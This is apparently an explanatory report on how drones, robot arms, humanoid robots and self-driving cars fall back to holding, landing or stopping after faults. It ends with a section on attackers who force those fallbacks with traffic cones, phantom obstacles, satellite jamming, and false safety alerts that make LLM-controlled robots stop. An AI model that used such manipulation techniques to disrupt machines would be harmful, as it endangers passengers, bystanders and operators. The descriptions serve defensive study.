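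A drone flying at 15 m/s that can brake at 3 m/s² needs 37.5 meters to stop, so the contingency volume must be at least that wide, plus a margin for delay and wind. If the drone loses all power at the outer edge of that volume, still moving at 15 m/s and 100 meters up, it falls for 4.5 seconds and travels another 68 meters horizontally, ignoring air resistance. The ground risk buffer has to cover that distance.

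Flight termination means ending a flight deliberately, for example by releasing a parachute or cutting power. Under SORA, an unplanned termination counts as a loss of control even if the drone comes down inside its permitted area. This rule is sensible because otherwise an operator could make an unreliable drone look safe by terminating every doubtful flight.

### US rules and the unfinished Part 108

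The FAA has approved some drone designs individually. Its criteria for a 24-kilogram delivery drone made by Wingcopter, published in the Federal Register (2022), require the drone to "automatically and immediately" carry out a safe, predetermined flight, loiter, landing or termination if it loses its control link. Wingcopter must show by test that a probable failure of the link, GPS or propulsion does not make the drone leave its operating area or go out of control. One pilot may be responsible for up to 20 of these drones, and the failure tests must use the highest ratio of drones to pilots. A parachute landing outside the operator's recovery zone counts as a "loss of flight", which the FAA does not allow in the reliability tests.

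A pilots' union asked the FAA to address drones losing their control link and navigation at the same time. The FAA answered that its criteria already covered this, and that degraded navigation is less worrying than a degraded link. It gave the example of a drone whose GPS reception is poor on the ground but improves above the trees. That is reasonable before takeoff, but a drone that loses its link in flight depends more on navigation, because nobody can steer it home. The criteria list both failures but don't expressly require testing them together.

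In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for flying drones beyond the pilot's visual line of sight (BVLOS). According to Pillsbury's *FAA Proposed Rule BVLOS*, drones would fly no higher than 400 feet (120 meters), and operators would need reliable communications and procedures for lost links. The FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* adds that manufacturers would test their aircraft against industry consensus standards, so those standards would probably contain much of the detail about failsafes.

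According to DLA Piper (2025), industry groups objected that the proposal effectively rules out flying by hand, because "flight coordinators" would only give high-level commands to automated systems. If the final rule keeps this limit, a person will rarely be able to take over when something goes wrong, so the aircraft's automatic responses will usually have to be adequate without human help.

By early December 2026, the FAA had still not issued its final Part 108 rule. It had missed a February 1 deadline set by executive order (DroneXL, 2026). It sent the final text for White House review on July 10, according to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026). It then missed Congress's December 7 deadline, as *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported the next day.

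The most contested provision concerns right of way. Crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to yield to drones in some circumstances (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). A pilot has to see a drone or predict its path to give way to it, which is harder if the drone has just turned around because it lost its link.

### From holding position to cutting power

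The table lists the main reactions from the mildest to the most drastic.

| Reaction | Typical trigger | What it needs | When it is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold position | A brief loss of link | Position and height | The battery is nearly empty, or another aircraft is approaching |
| Continue the planned route | Lost link on an approved route | Position, and protection from other traffic | The fault affects navigation |
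| Return home | Lost link or low battery | Position, a correct home point, enough energy and a clear path | There is a strong headwind or an obstacle on the way |
| Divert to another site | Too little energy to reach home | Position and an up-to-date list of sites | People are using the site |
| Land at once | Very low battery or a poor position estimate | Height, and preferably position and a view of the ground | The drone is over water, a road or a crowd |
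| Release a parachute | Tumbling or loss of several motors | A working trigger and enough height | The drone is too low, or the wind is blowing toward a motorway |
| Cut power | Imminent escape from the permitted area, with no parachute | A working trigger | The drone is above people |

The milder reactions generally need more working equipment, much as a car needs better perception to reach the shoulder than to stop in its lane. So a drone with several faults may have only the harsher ones left.

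Continuing to the destination can be the safest choice after a lost link. If a drone is 200 meters from its destination and 3 kilometers from home, turning back means flying over many more people.

Wind can also make a return impossible. At an airspeed of 15 m/s with an 8 m/s tailwind, a drone flies 3 kilometers out in 130 seconds. The flight back against the same wind takes 429 seconds, more than three times as long. If the drone turned back at half battery, it would run out of power well short of home.

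### How PX4 ranks simultaneous failures

PX4 is a widely used open-source autopilot. Its *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* ranks the possible actions from least to most severe: warn, hold, return, land, stop the motors, and terminate the flight. After most faults, the drone first holds for a set time so that the user can notice and override the reaction. If several faults occur together, PX4 carries out the most severe of the actions configured for them.

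The next table assumes a multicopter on an automatic flight, set to return after a lost link and with the recommended battery settings.

| Faults | Reaction |
|---|---|
| Lost link | Hold, then return |
| Lost link and low battery | Return |
| Lost link and nearly empty battery | Land |
| Lost link and no global position, but a local position estimate | Land |
| Lost link and no position estimate at all | Descend without controlling sideways drift |

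With the last reaction, a drone that descends from 60 meters at 1.5 m/s in an 8 m/s wind may drift up to 320 meters before it reaches the ground.

This ranking reflects how drastic an action is, which may differ from how dangerous it is. If one fault calls for a return and another for a landing, PX4 lands the drone, even over a lake when it could reach the shore. An older version of PX4, described in *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, ignored the configured action for a second fault while the drone was responding to the first, and separate code decided what to do. ArduPilot, a competing autopilot, takes no new action at a low-battery alarm if the drone is already returning or landing, according to *Battery Failsafe*. This avoids an unnecessary landing on the way home, but it relies on the battery having enough charge to finish the trip.

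PX4 can also compare the remaining flight time with the time needed to get home, which is better than using a fixed battery percentage. But this check never triggers and gives no warning if the user has not entered the battery's capacity, or if there is no valid home point or position estimate. In those cases, only the fixed battery levels protect the drone.

A newer PX4 feature copies SORA's volumes with two virtual boundaries, called geofences. Crossing the inner one makes the drone hold, return or land, and crossing the outer one typically terminates the flight. For a multicopter, PX4 recommends a gap between the two of at least the braking distance, v²/(2a), plus a margin for wind and position error. The software does not check that the inner boundary has the milder action, so a user could set the two actions the wrong way round.

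### When the home point or position is wrong

A returning drone flies to stored coordinates, called the home point. If it took off from a boat moving at 5 m/s, the boat will be 3 kilometers from that point after ten minutes, and the drone will land in the water unless someone has updated the coordinates. The software can check that a home point is stored, but that check doesn't show whether anyone is still there.

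An error in the drone's position estimate affects several reactions at once. If the estimate is 40 meters too far east, the drone lands 40 meters west of its pad. It also flies 40 meters past a western geofence before reacting, because the geofence check uses the same estimate.

PX4 can compare the positions from two satellite receivers. In flight, it reports a fault if they disagree by more than 5 meters horizontally or 10 meters vertically for two seconds. By default it only issues a warning, but the user can set the aircraft to return, land or terminate the flight. The comparison does not show which receiver is wrong, so an aircraft returning home relies on a position that may be false. Over open ground, landing is probably better. Two receivers can also agree on a wrong position, for example when both pick up signals reflected by the same building.

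A fixed-wing drone that loses all satellite data cannot hover until the data return. If the PX4 autopilot has no usable position, it flies the drone in a circle at a constant bank angle for a set time and then descends. The circle drifts with the wind, moving 600 meters per minute in a 10 m/s wind.

A drone that relies on its pilot when it loses positioning can drift and crash. In December 2019, a DJI M600 Pro on an automated flight in Wallsend, in the north of England, developed a GPS and compass error and switched to a mode in which the pilot had to hold its position by hand. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that it drifted with the wind until it hit the roof of a house and fell into the garden. The drone could still keep itself level, but it had the same weakness as a car that hands over control without warning, because it needed a pilot to take over at once.

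### Choosing where to land

A landing-site system has to work out which sites the drone can reach and how much harm a landing could do at each. It should then check the chosen site on the way down, because a field listed as empty in the database may now have a football match on it.

The best landing site depends on how badly damaged the drone is. Suppose there is a park 200 meters away, where a landing has a 0.1% chance of hitting somebody, and an empty landing pad 1.5 kilometers away. If the drone falls on the way to either, it has a 10% chance of hitting someone. A badly damaged drone with a 2% chance of falling per kilometer should use the park, because the total risk is 0.14% for the park and 0.3% for the pad. A nearly healthy drone with a 0.2% chance of falling per kilometer should fly to the pad, because the total risk is then about 0.10% for the park and 0.03% for the pad.

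Ancel, Young and colleagues, in *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management*, describe a NASA monitor that chooses among landing, returning, holding and continuing. It runs separately from the drone's commercial autopilot. A probability model uses data on the motors, batteries, wind and autopilot to estimate the chance of losing control. Another program predicts where the drone would crash and how likely it would be to kill or seriously injure someone there. A table then combines the two probabilities into a recommendation. If hazards call for different reactions, the order of priority is landing, returning, holding, then continuing. The team found one design error by running 92 test cases on the ground, and all the cases passed after they corrected it.

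On March 16, 2022, NASA flew a 1.6-kilometer triangular route over a simulated city, at up to 104 meters. The team adjusted the thresholds to provoke reactions.

| Situation | Probability of losing control | Probability of a casualty in a crash | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong simulated wind | 10% | 31% | Return |
| Same wind, with a building sheltering the people below | 10% | 0% | Continue |
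| Too close to a building | 10% | 0% | Hold |
| Less than two minutes of battery estimated | 100% | 71% | Land |
| Low battery over the most crowded area | 100% | 83% | Land |

The first two rows show the benefit of considering what is below the drone, since the same fault led to different recommendations. The last row shows a weakness, because once the probability of losing control reaches 50%, the table's recommendation is always to land, even in a crowd with 30 people per 100 square meters.

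A landing-site system might have avoided this. When the battery estimate first fell below 120 seconds, the drone was about 99 meters up. Descending at 2 m/s would take about 50 seconds, leaving 70 seconds in which it could fly 700 meters at 10 m/s. But the battery estimate still needed calibration, so a drone that used all 70 seconds might have run out of power before landing. The monitor also did not send its commands to the autopilot in this flight, so the test covered its recommendations but not how well the drone would have carried them out.

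Ancel and colleagues cite a separate approach, Assured Contingency Landing Management, that does choose among sites. It determines whether the drone is still controllable and which sites the drone can reach, then minimizes a penalty based on population, air traffic and distance.

Learned methods can find landing sites that no database contains. A neural network labels each part of a camera image as grass, road, roof, water or person, and software looks for a large enough patch away from hazards. This is difficult from high up because people and other small hazards cover few pixels. From a height of 100 meters, a camera with a 60-degree field of view and 1,000 pixels across captures a strip 115 meters wide, so a person half a meter wide covers only about 4 pixels, compared with 14 from 30 meters. The images show more detail as the drone descends, but by then it has less height and energy left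 to go elsewhere.

FORTRESS, described earlier, instead looks for candidate sites during normal flight, before the drone has to give up any height.

### Parachute or free fall

If the drone can no longer fly, the remaining choice is whether it falls freely or under a parachute. The next table compares the two for a 10-kilogram drone that starts at 100 meters with a forward speed of 15 m/s. The calculations assume no air resistance in the free fall, and a parachute that opens instantly and descends at 5 m/s in a wind of 8 m/s.

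| | Cutting power | Parachute |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the ground | 4.5 s | 20 s |
| Horizontal distance | 68 m | 160 m |
| Impact speed | 47 m/s | 9.4 m/s |
| Impact energy | 10,900 J | 450 J |

The parachute reduces the impact energy by a factor of about 25, but more than doubles the distance over which the drone may come down. The parachute is usually the better choice over a town, but an immediate fall into an empty field could be safer beside a busy motorway.

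Parachutes can also fail. In January 2019, a Swiss Post delivery drone came down in Lake Zurich under its parachute. In May, another released its parachute over Zurich, but the line connecting the parachute to the drone broke. The drone crashed near a group of children without hurting anyone.

In July 2019, a 95-kilogram Alauda Airspeeder stopped responding to its remote pilot during a demonstration at Goodwood in southern England. The pilot used the kill switch, which had no effect. The aircraft climbed to about 8,000 feet, entering controlled airspace, and crashed about 40 meters from occupied houses when its battery ran out. Britain's accident investigators found the aircraft's design and build quality poor.

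A flight termination system has to work when almost everything else has failed, but it must not activate by accident. The criteria in the Federal Register require a test of the pilot's ability to end the flight safely and a safeguard against ending it inadvertently. In PX4, termination after a detected failure is off by default, which prevents false activations, but operators who need this protection have to switch it on.

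A geofence also has to act before the drone reaches the boundary, because if it cuts power after the drone has crossed, the wreckage will land outside. NASA's Safeguard, a separate unit on the drone in the 2022 flight, continuously predicts where the drone would fall if it lost all power, and issues a critical warning while it would still land inside the boundary. In the example above, Safeguard would have to issue that warning at least 68 meters before the edge.

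### Lost link on a large aircraft

A small drone below 400 feet can usually stop, return or land within minutes. A large remotely piloted aircraft such as the Predator B weighs several tonnes, cannot hover and may have fuel for many hours. It also flies among crewed aircraft, so air traffic controllers need to know where it will go if it loses the link to its pilot.

Before a flight, the operator of an uncrewed aircraft agrees with air traffic control on a route for it to follow if it loses its control link. The aircraft might continue on its cleared route for an agreed time, then fly to a holding point and try to reconnect, and finally go to a planned landing site. This route may be longer than the best one for the aircraft alone, but controllers can clear other traffic only from a path they can predict. Controllers commonly keep aircraft at cruising altitudes at least 5 nautical miles apart,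 a distance an aircraft covers in 90 seconds at 200 knots. An immediate turn toward home could therefore create a conflict before anyone on the ground understands what is happening. In the United States, the aircraft can transmit transponder code 7400 to show that it has lost its link.

In an accident near Nogales, Arizona, on April 25, 2006, the pilot of a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B triggered the aircraft's lost-link procedure after its engine had stopped. The pilot's console had locked up, and the pilot had transferred control to a second console. According to the NTSB, a lever there was in a position that cut off the fuel, which stopped the engine. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why, and switched off the ground transmitter to start the lost-link procedure.

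Under that procedure, the aircraft was supposed to climb to 15,000 feet and follow a preset course until the link returned, but it could not climb without an engine. It sank below the line of sight of the ground antenna and crashed. It had also shut down its transponder to save battery power, so controllers lost that information too. The procedure was designed for a working aircraft with a broken radio link. Using it for an engine failure cut the aircraft off from the only people who could still have noticed the lever.

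## When does stopping make a robot more dangerous?

Designers can usually respond to a fault in a factory robot arm by stopping it. This is safer than stopping a car or a drone because the arm has no traffic behind it, cannot fall from the air, and is often fenced off from people. But stopping can still hurt someone if the arm is pressing on a person or holding something heavy, and a two-legged robot may fall over when its power goes off.

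### Three ways to stop an arm

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories by what happens to the power. The last column shows when robot arms from the Danish manufacturer Universal Robots use each category.

| Category | Power | Movement | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | Each joint brakes as fast as it can | Faults and exceeded safety limits |
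| 1 | Off once the arm has stopped | The arm brakes along its programmed path | Emergency stops |
| 2 | Stays on | The arm brakes, then holds its position | Protective stops |

When a category 0 stop cuts power to a robot arm, the arm can leave its path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. A motor without power only coasts, as Schneider Electric's *Definitions* points out, so a raised arm also needs mechanical brakes to keep gravity from pulling it down. A category 2 stop, which leaves the power on, is gentler but relies on working electronics. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop category* describes a safeguard in which the arm monitors its position while stopped and cuts the power if it moves. If the fault is in the safety electronics themselves, the arm can't rely on a controlled stop and has to use category 0, the roughest kind.

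A person usually triggers an emergency stop by pressing a red button. The stop overrides all other controls and lasts until somebody resets it by hand, according to the manufacturer ABB. A sensor triggers a protective stop, for example when someone breaks the beams of a light curtain. ManualsLib's *Robot stopping functions*, a robot manual, warns that an emergency stop is no substitute for safeguarding. The button helps only if somebody sees the danger in time and can reach it.

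ISO revised the main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the new edition with the 2011 one. The new edition adds safety functions that limit a robot's stopping time and distance, and one that checks that a robot standing still under power stays still. The arm must also hold a safe position if the power fails. For most robots, safety functions must meet performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Small, slow and weak robots (at most 10 kg, 250 mm/s and 50 newtons) need only level b, which allows up to ten per million hours.

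The revision also drops the term "collaborative robot", because whether people can safely work beside an arm depends on the whole application. For example, a light, slow arm holding a knife is still dangerous.

### Slowing down as a person approaches

In speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure the distance between a person and the arm. The arm slows as the person approaches and stops if the distance falls below a protective minimum. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula, which ISO has now made a binding part of ISO 10218:

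S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person walks before the arm has stopped, S_r is how far the arm moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is its braking distance. C is how far the person can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects them. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 m/s² and a margin of 0.25 meters, which here stands for the last three terms. An arm moving toward the person at 1 m/s needs 0.4 seconds to brake, so

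S_p = 1.6 × 0.55 + 1 × 0.15 + 1²/(2 × 2.5) + 0.25 = 0.88 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 1.48 m

| Speed of the arm | Protective distance |
|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 1.48 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.94 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.70 m |
| Standing still | 0.49 m |

The arm can therefore keep working at half speed when the person is a meter away, but it must have stopped by the time they are within half a meter. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a simpler system that reduces the speed linearly between an outer warning boundary and an inner stopping boundary.

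Poor sensor data lengthens the distance a robot must keep from people. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, designers must calculate this distance using the software's worst-case running time, not the average. At an arm speed of 1 m/s, each extra tenth of a second adds 26 centimeters. A neural network that is usually fast but occasionally takes an extra half second to locate a person would nearly double the distance in the example.

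Frequent stops also reduce output. In a 15,000-second simulation by Parma and colleagues, an arm that followed the conventional speed limit averaged 15% of its normal speed and completed 41 rounds of its task. With a controller that could also steer it around the person, the arm completed 994 rounds, but it strayed far from its planned path, which could make it hit other equipment. Monitoring can slow production much less. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports that a stop zone that grows and shrinks with the arm's speed added 11% to production time.

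### When a stopped robot keeps doing harm

Parma and colleagues' controller brakes as hard as possible when it cannot find a safe command. They call this the safest response, and it is, as long as the arm is not already touching anyone.

ISO 10218 distinguishes a blow, after which the body part can recoil, from clamping, in which it cannot. Suppose an arm has pressed a hand 2 millimeters into a table edge, and the hand resists with 75 newtons per millimeter. If the arm stops and holds its position, it keeps pressing with 150 newtons. Cutting the power does not free the hand either, because the brakes lock the joints. The arm needs to back away by a few millimeters or let the person push it away. ABB's emergency stop leaves one circuit powered so that somebody can release the brakes by hand in this kind of situation. But releasing the brakes can also let the arm sink onto a person below it.

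Cutting power to a gripper creates a similar conflict. If the gripper needs power to stay closed, it drops its load, and a 5-kilogram part falling 1.5 meters lands with 74 joules of energy. A spring that closes the gripper when the power fails prevents this, but it also keeps a caught finger trapped. The right choice depends on what the gripper carries and who works near it, so the 2025 edition treats gripper hazards separately.

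A mobile robot that stops where it is may block a fire exit, and if its brakes lock, people may be unable to push it aside. It should move clear of the doorway before stopping, provided its sensors can still detect the people around it. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine creates the same problem.

A surgical robot can injure a patient by stopping. Organs near the diaphragm move by a centimeter or more with each breath, so an instrument fixed in space can tear the tissue that moves against it. An instrument that goes limp can sink deeper. A surgical robot therefore needs a way for the surgeon to withdraw the instruments by hand after a fault. ISO 10218 does not cover this case because its scope excludes medical, service and consumer robots (ISO, 2025).

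### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A two-legged robot stays upright only because its controller keeps correcting its balance, so cutting the power while it is walking makes it fall. Machine safety standards, however, assume that a machine without power is safe. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this problem the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

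As a rough estimate, if a humanoid 1.3 meters tall and weighing 35 kilograms tipped over like a rigid rod, its head would hit the floor at 6.2 m/s and the fall would release about 220 joules. Crouching to half its height first would halve the energy.

Ding and colleagues at Siemens tested a Unitree G1 humanoid in a 3 by 1.5 meter cell with a light curtain on its open side. When somebody broke the beams, a safety controller sent a wireless command and the robot came to a balanced standstill. Detecting the person and delivering the command took up to 0.12 seconds, and the robot then took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. The whole process therefore took at most about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 1.8 meters in that time, which is more than the shorter side of the cell.

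The robot also stopped when the researchers cut the connection, taking 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in each of the 12 trials and never falling. That is encouraging, but 12 trials are too few to rule out a fall rate of one in five.

An abrupt halt can tip a legged robot over. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step first. Standing still also depends on the sensors and software that keep the robot balanced, so if the anomalous input comes from the tilt sensor, the fallback may fail for the same reason as normal operation. In a conventional machine, two switches cut the power, and in Siemens' reference example they fail dangerously about 1.5 times per billion hours. Nobody has established a comparable figure for the balancing software that replaces them.

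In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), Sun, Pan and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether a humanoid robot can still stop safely. They recorded the robot's states while it picked up, carried and put down an object, then simulated an emergency stop from each state. In each stop, the robot tried to move into a standing posture with both feet on the ground. Stopping was most dangerous while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, typically because its upper body hit something as it moved into that posture.

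On data from the real robot, the monitor recognized 94.1% of unsafe states and 70.0% of safe ones, so it would often stop the robot unnecessarily. On simulated floors with more grip, its accuracy on unsafe states fell from 88.8% to 74.7% because the robot tripped over the edges of its feet as it braked. With a stricter threshold, the monitor recognized over 99% of unsafe states in simulation, and Sun and colleagues argue that this meets SIL 2, an industrial safety level. That claim seems too strong, since SIL 2 also requires evidence about hardware and software failures. Ding and colleagues, three of whom helped develop the monitor, say that the monitor does not by itself support certification.

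A robot could also sit or kneel before its power goes off. This would be a true category 1 stop, and the robot would then need no electricity to stay safe, but it has to keep its balance on the way down. If it cannot, it can try to fall in a way that does less harm. Ding and colleagues cite research going back to 2002 on falls that limit damage to the robot. Protecting bystanders also requires the robot to detect where people are and fall away from them. Ding and colleagues measured stopping times but not the force of a fall.

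### Standards for balancing robots in late 2026

No published ISO standard covers balancing robots in factories. According to the proposal for a new one, which the British trade association MTA has made available, the standard for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not apply to industry.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning those that need active control to balance and could become unstable without power. According to ISO, it had reached the committee draft stage, at which national standards bodies comment on the text, by June 2026. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* reports that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. Publication is therefore unlikely before mid-2028. This first part covers only the robots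 themselves, in workplaces closed to the public. A second part will cover how they are integrated into a workplace. Germany's standards institute, DIN, lists a planned European version.

China is also moving quickly on standards for humanoids. A draft plan from August 2026 calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). In *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, 周 and 张 (2026) report that the industry ministry announced a consultation on December 2 on plans for nine mandatory standards, including one on mechanical safety and another on electrical safety. These are proposals to start writing standards, so they do not yet settle how a humanoid should stop. Meanwhile, the government wants the capacity to deploy humanoids on a scale of 10,000.

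### Pausing, retrying and asking for help

Many newer robot arms follow a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Such a policy can fail on ordinary input, and without endangering anyone. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes a simulated arm that missed a bowl and then carried its empty gripper to the plate. *EqC* (2026) points out that a policy may also cope well with an unfamiliar scene, so a monitor that reacts only to novelty triggers needless requests for help.

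*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reacts to actual failures. A vision-language model regularly compares recent images with the initial scene. If something has gone wrong, such as a ring stuck on the tip of a peg, a second learned policy tries to fix it within a fixed time. The model then checks whether the scene is usable again, and the arm starts a new attempt. If no known fix works, a person demonstrates one, and the system learns from the demonstration.

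On four tasks with real robots, most of the improvement came from additional training of the policy, which raised the success rate from 23.8% to 77.5%. The recovery skills raised it further to 87.5%. On one task, the share of attempts that needed a person fell from 87.5% to zero over four rounds of training.

A retry can also succeed by luck. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this in simulation by rerunning failed attempts from the start with no correction. On a hammering task, 43.2% of the failures then succeeded, compared with 63.5% when a learned program briefly took over. Correction raised the task's overall success rate from 54.0% to 67.5% but had no detectable effect on three other tasks.

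Pausing the arm changed the success rate by less than two percentage points. Moving it back to an earlier position and letting the policy continue helped about as much as the learned correction. The monitor had detected all 208 failures in a separate test, so the difficulty was choosing a useful response. *Body and Soul* (2026) found the same difficulty when a large model supervised a learned policy. Only 11 of 35 failed attempts recovered after the model intervened.

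Asking a person for help can be worse than trying again. In *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), a robot with a retry limit of two needed 10.4 seconds of human time per success, compared with 2.3 seconds under the alternative rule. The limit did not make the robot more successful, probably because one failure did not make the next more likely. The robot placed an object successfully in 8 of 13 attempts right after a failed placement, and in 28 of 47 attempts overall.

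In some tasks, a robot arm can wait or back away at little risk. But an arm that freezes while holding a pan over a flame, or retreats while pouring boiling water, can injure someone.

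## Can an attacker stop a system by triggering its fallback?

If a car, drone or robot reliably stops, lands or asks for help when an input looks wrong, anyone who can make an input look wrong can interrupt its work without breaking into its software. For example, a robot arm that stops when its camera detects a hand will also stop if someone makes it detect a hand that isn't there. Security researchers call this kind of attack denial of service, a term from computer networks for making a service unavailable.

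Having the machine ignore doubtful alarms would make it harder to force a stop, but it would also help an attacker who wants a crash, who only has to hide a real obstacle or discredit the warnings about it. Designers have to plan for both kinds of attacker. A false stop can also cause a collision from behind.

### Traffic cones and robotaxis

In July 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled Waymo and Cruise robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes the group, Safe Street Rebel, as anonymous and anti-car. The group was campaigning against the expansion of the two services (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). A car cannot drive away from a cone on its hood, so somebody probably has to lift it off.

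The local news site Mission Local followed four members on the night of July 8. They met at about 9:30 p.m. and reached their third and last car at 10:40. If each car stood still for 20 minutes (an invented figure), the four kept about one car out of service on average during that time.

Deliberate blocking has continued in Denver, where Waymo started its service in September 2026. *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf) reports that police believe one man has thrown eggs at Waymo cars around 30 times, sometimes blocking them with his own car and with cones. Seven of the incidents happened in October (Tangermann, 2026, *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*). The district attorney's office said it did not believe this was a crime, because there was no damage, but officials are still looking for a legal way to stop him. Waymo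 says it had to take cars out of service and pay up to $2,000 for cleaning. Vandalism laws are poorly suited to attacks on a fallback, because these can stop a machine without damaging it.

A stationary car can also trap its passengers. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that in May 2026, two vandals attacked an immobilized Waymo in San Francisco for about ten minutes while a passenger sat inside. The passenger could not get customer service to move the car. It is unclear what had immobilized it.

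### Planners that stop for harmless objects

A planner can also stop for objects that are not in its way. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) tested three planners from two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, for cases where harmless objects or ordinary traffic changed the car's plan when they should not have. It did not count stops for objects directly ahead, where stopping is correct.

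The researchers found nine flaws, at least one in each planner. Seven made the car stop permanently, one kept it from reaching its destination in another way, and one caused an emergency stop. In one simulation, the car stopped in front of a clear lane and was still there about 30 minutes later. They then read the code and confirmed that the car would never have moved again.

For safety, the researchers drove a real car by hand past harmless roadside objects instead of letting it drive itself, and ran Autoware's software on the recorded lidar data. The software produced a decision to stop in every frame. Real sensor data can therefore trigger the flaw, but the experiment did not show a real car stopping by itself.

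Only one of the nine flaws looks like a programming mistake. The other eight come from cautious design, such as wide safety margins or pessimistic guesses about what nearby people and vehicles will do. Wan and colleagues consider these hard to fix because narrower margins might cause collisions. Both systems have probably changed since 2022, and the study did not test any commercial robotaxi.

### False obstacles and false alerts

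Later studies fed machines false information instead of exploiting how they react to real objects. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) and *PHANTOM* (2025) used driving simulators. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) also used a real test vehicle. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) studied household robots that take spoken instructions.

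| Study | System | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganiuly and colleagues | Emergency braking and adaptive cruise control | Simulation | Emergency braking in 41.8% of motorway runs with a false obstacle |
| *PHANTOM* | Camera-based object detection | Simulation | Hard braking, with a risk of rear-end collisions |
| Yahia and colleagues | Autoware | Real test vehicle and simulation | Braking for obstacles that did not exist |
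| Steinberg and Gal | Four vision-language models | Simulated decisions, no physical robot | Stops in up to 98.3% of trials |

Ganiuly and colleagues inserted errors into the output of the car's object detector rather than carrying out a physical attack. Without these errors, the car used emergency braking in 6.1% of runs across all scenarios, always for a real hazard. Very short errors were often enough to make the car brake. In 72.6% of the false stops, the phantom obstacle lasted less than 0.3 seconds.

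The 98.3% figure is the worst case in Steinberg and Gal's experiment and comes from false safety alerts during a longer conversation. Across all the alerts and defenses they tried, the models stopped in an average of 2 to 14% of trials, depending on the model and how the alert reached it. Two different alerts were two to four times as effective as the same alert sent twice, apparently because the models treated them as independent evidence of an emergency.

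An attacker may also need some skill. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes placing objects near a parked car to make a real automated vehicle, travelling at 5 km/h, wrongly predict the parked car's path. This worked in all five trials with chosen positions and in none of the five with random ones. Ordinary clutter is therefore unlikely to cause this error, and normal road testing could easily miss it.

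### Jamming and false positions

Attacks on satellite navigation have had larger effects outside the laboratory. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with noise, while spoofing replaces them with false ones. Drone light shows are particularly vulnerable because many small aircraft fly close together and rely on satellite signals to determine their positions.

In the clearest example of a triggered fallback, jamming or spoofing disrupted a show of 70 drones in Dortmund, Germany, shortly after takeoff in September 2024, and the control system shut off the motors, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Drotek Io Star, Saturday 21 September 2024*, which draws on the German accident investigators. Several drones were badly damaged. In Hong Kong in 2018, 46 of 100 drones crashed, causing HK$1 million in damage and leading to a criminal investigation. *GPS Signal Jamming Destroys China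 Drone Show* (2018), by the RNT Foundation, which campaigns for backups to satellite navigation, attributes the crashes to jamming.

It is often harder to establish whether someone triggered a fallback deliberately. On July 4, 2024, 55 of 200 drones fell during a show in SeaTac, Washington. The operator's chief executive said that several had lost GPS and gone into emergency landing instead of returning to their launch point (FLYING, *Questions Remain After July Fourth Drone Show Falls Apart*). They came down in a lake, which DRONELIFE (2024) describes as safer than an erratic flight home. The FAA was still investigating, so deliberate jamming was only a suspicion.

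Authorities can also trigger a fallback by accident. In Quanzhou, China, in December 2024, they reportedly jammed a camera drone they hadn't been told about and brought down an art show's drones as well. The loss was about $1.4 million, according to RNT Foundation's *Massive drone show destroyed by jamming*.

Airliners have better backups, but interference can still force them to turn around. CBC (2024) reported that two Finnair flights returned to Helsinki in April 2024 after their GPS stopped working, because there was no certified alternative for the landing. The aircraft could still fly safely without GPS, so the failure cut the trips short without causing an accident.

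### From one machine to a fleet

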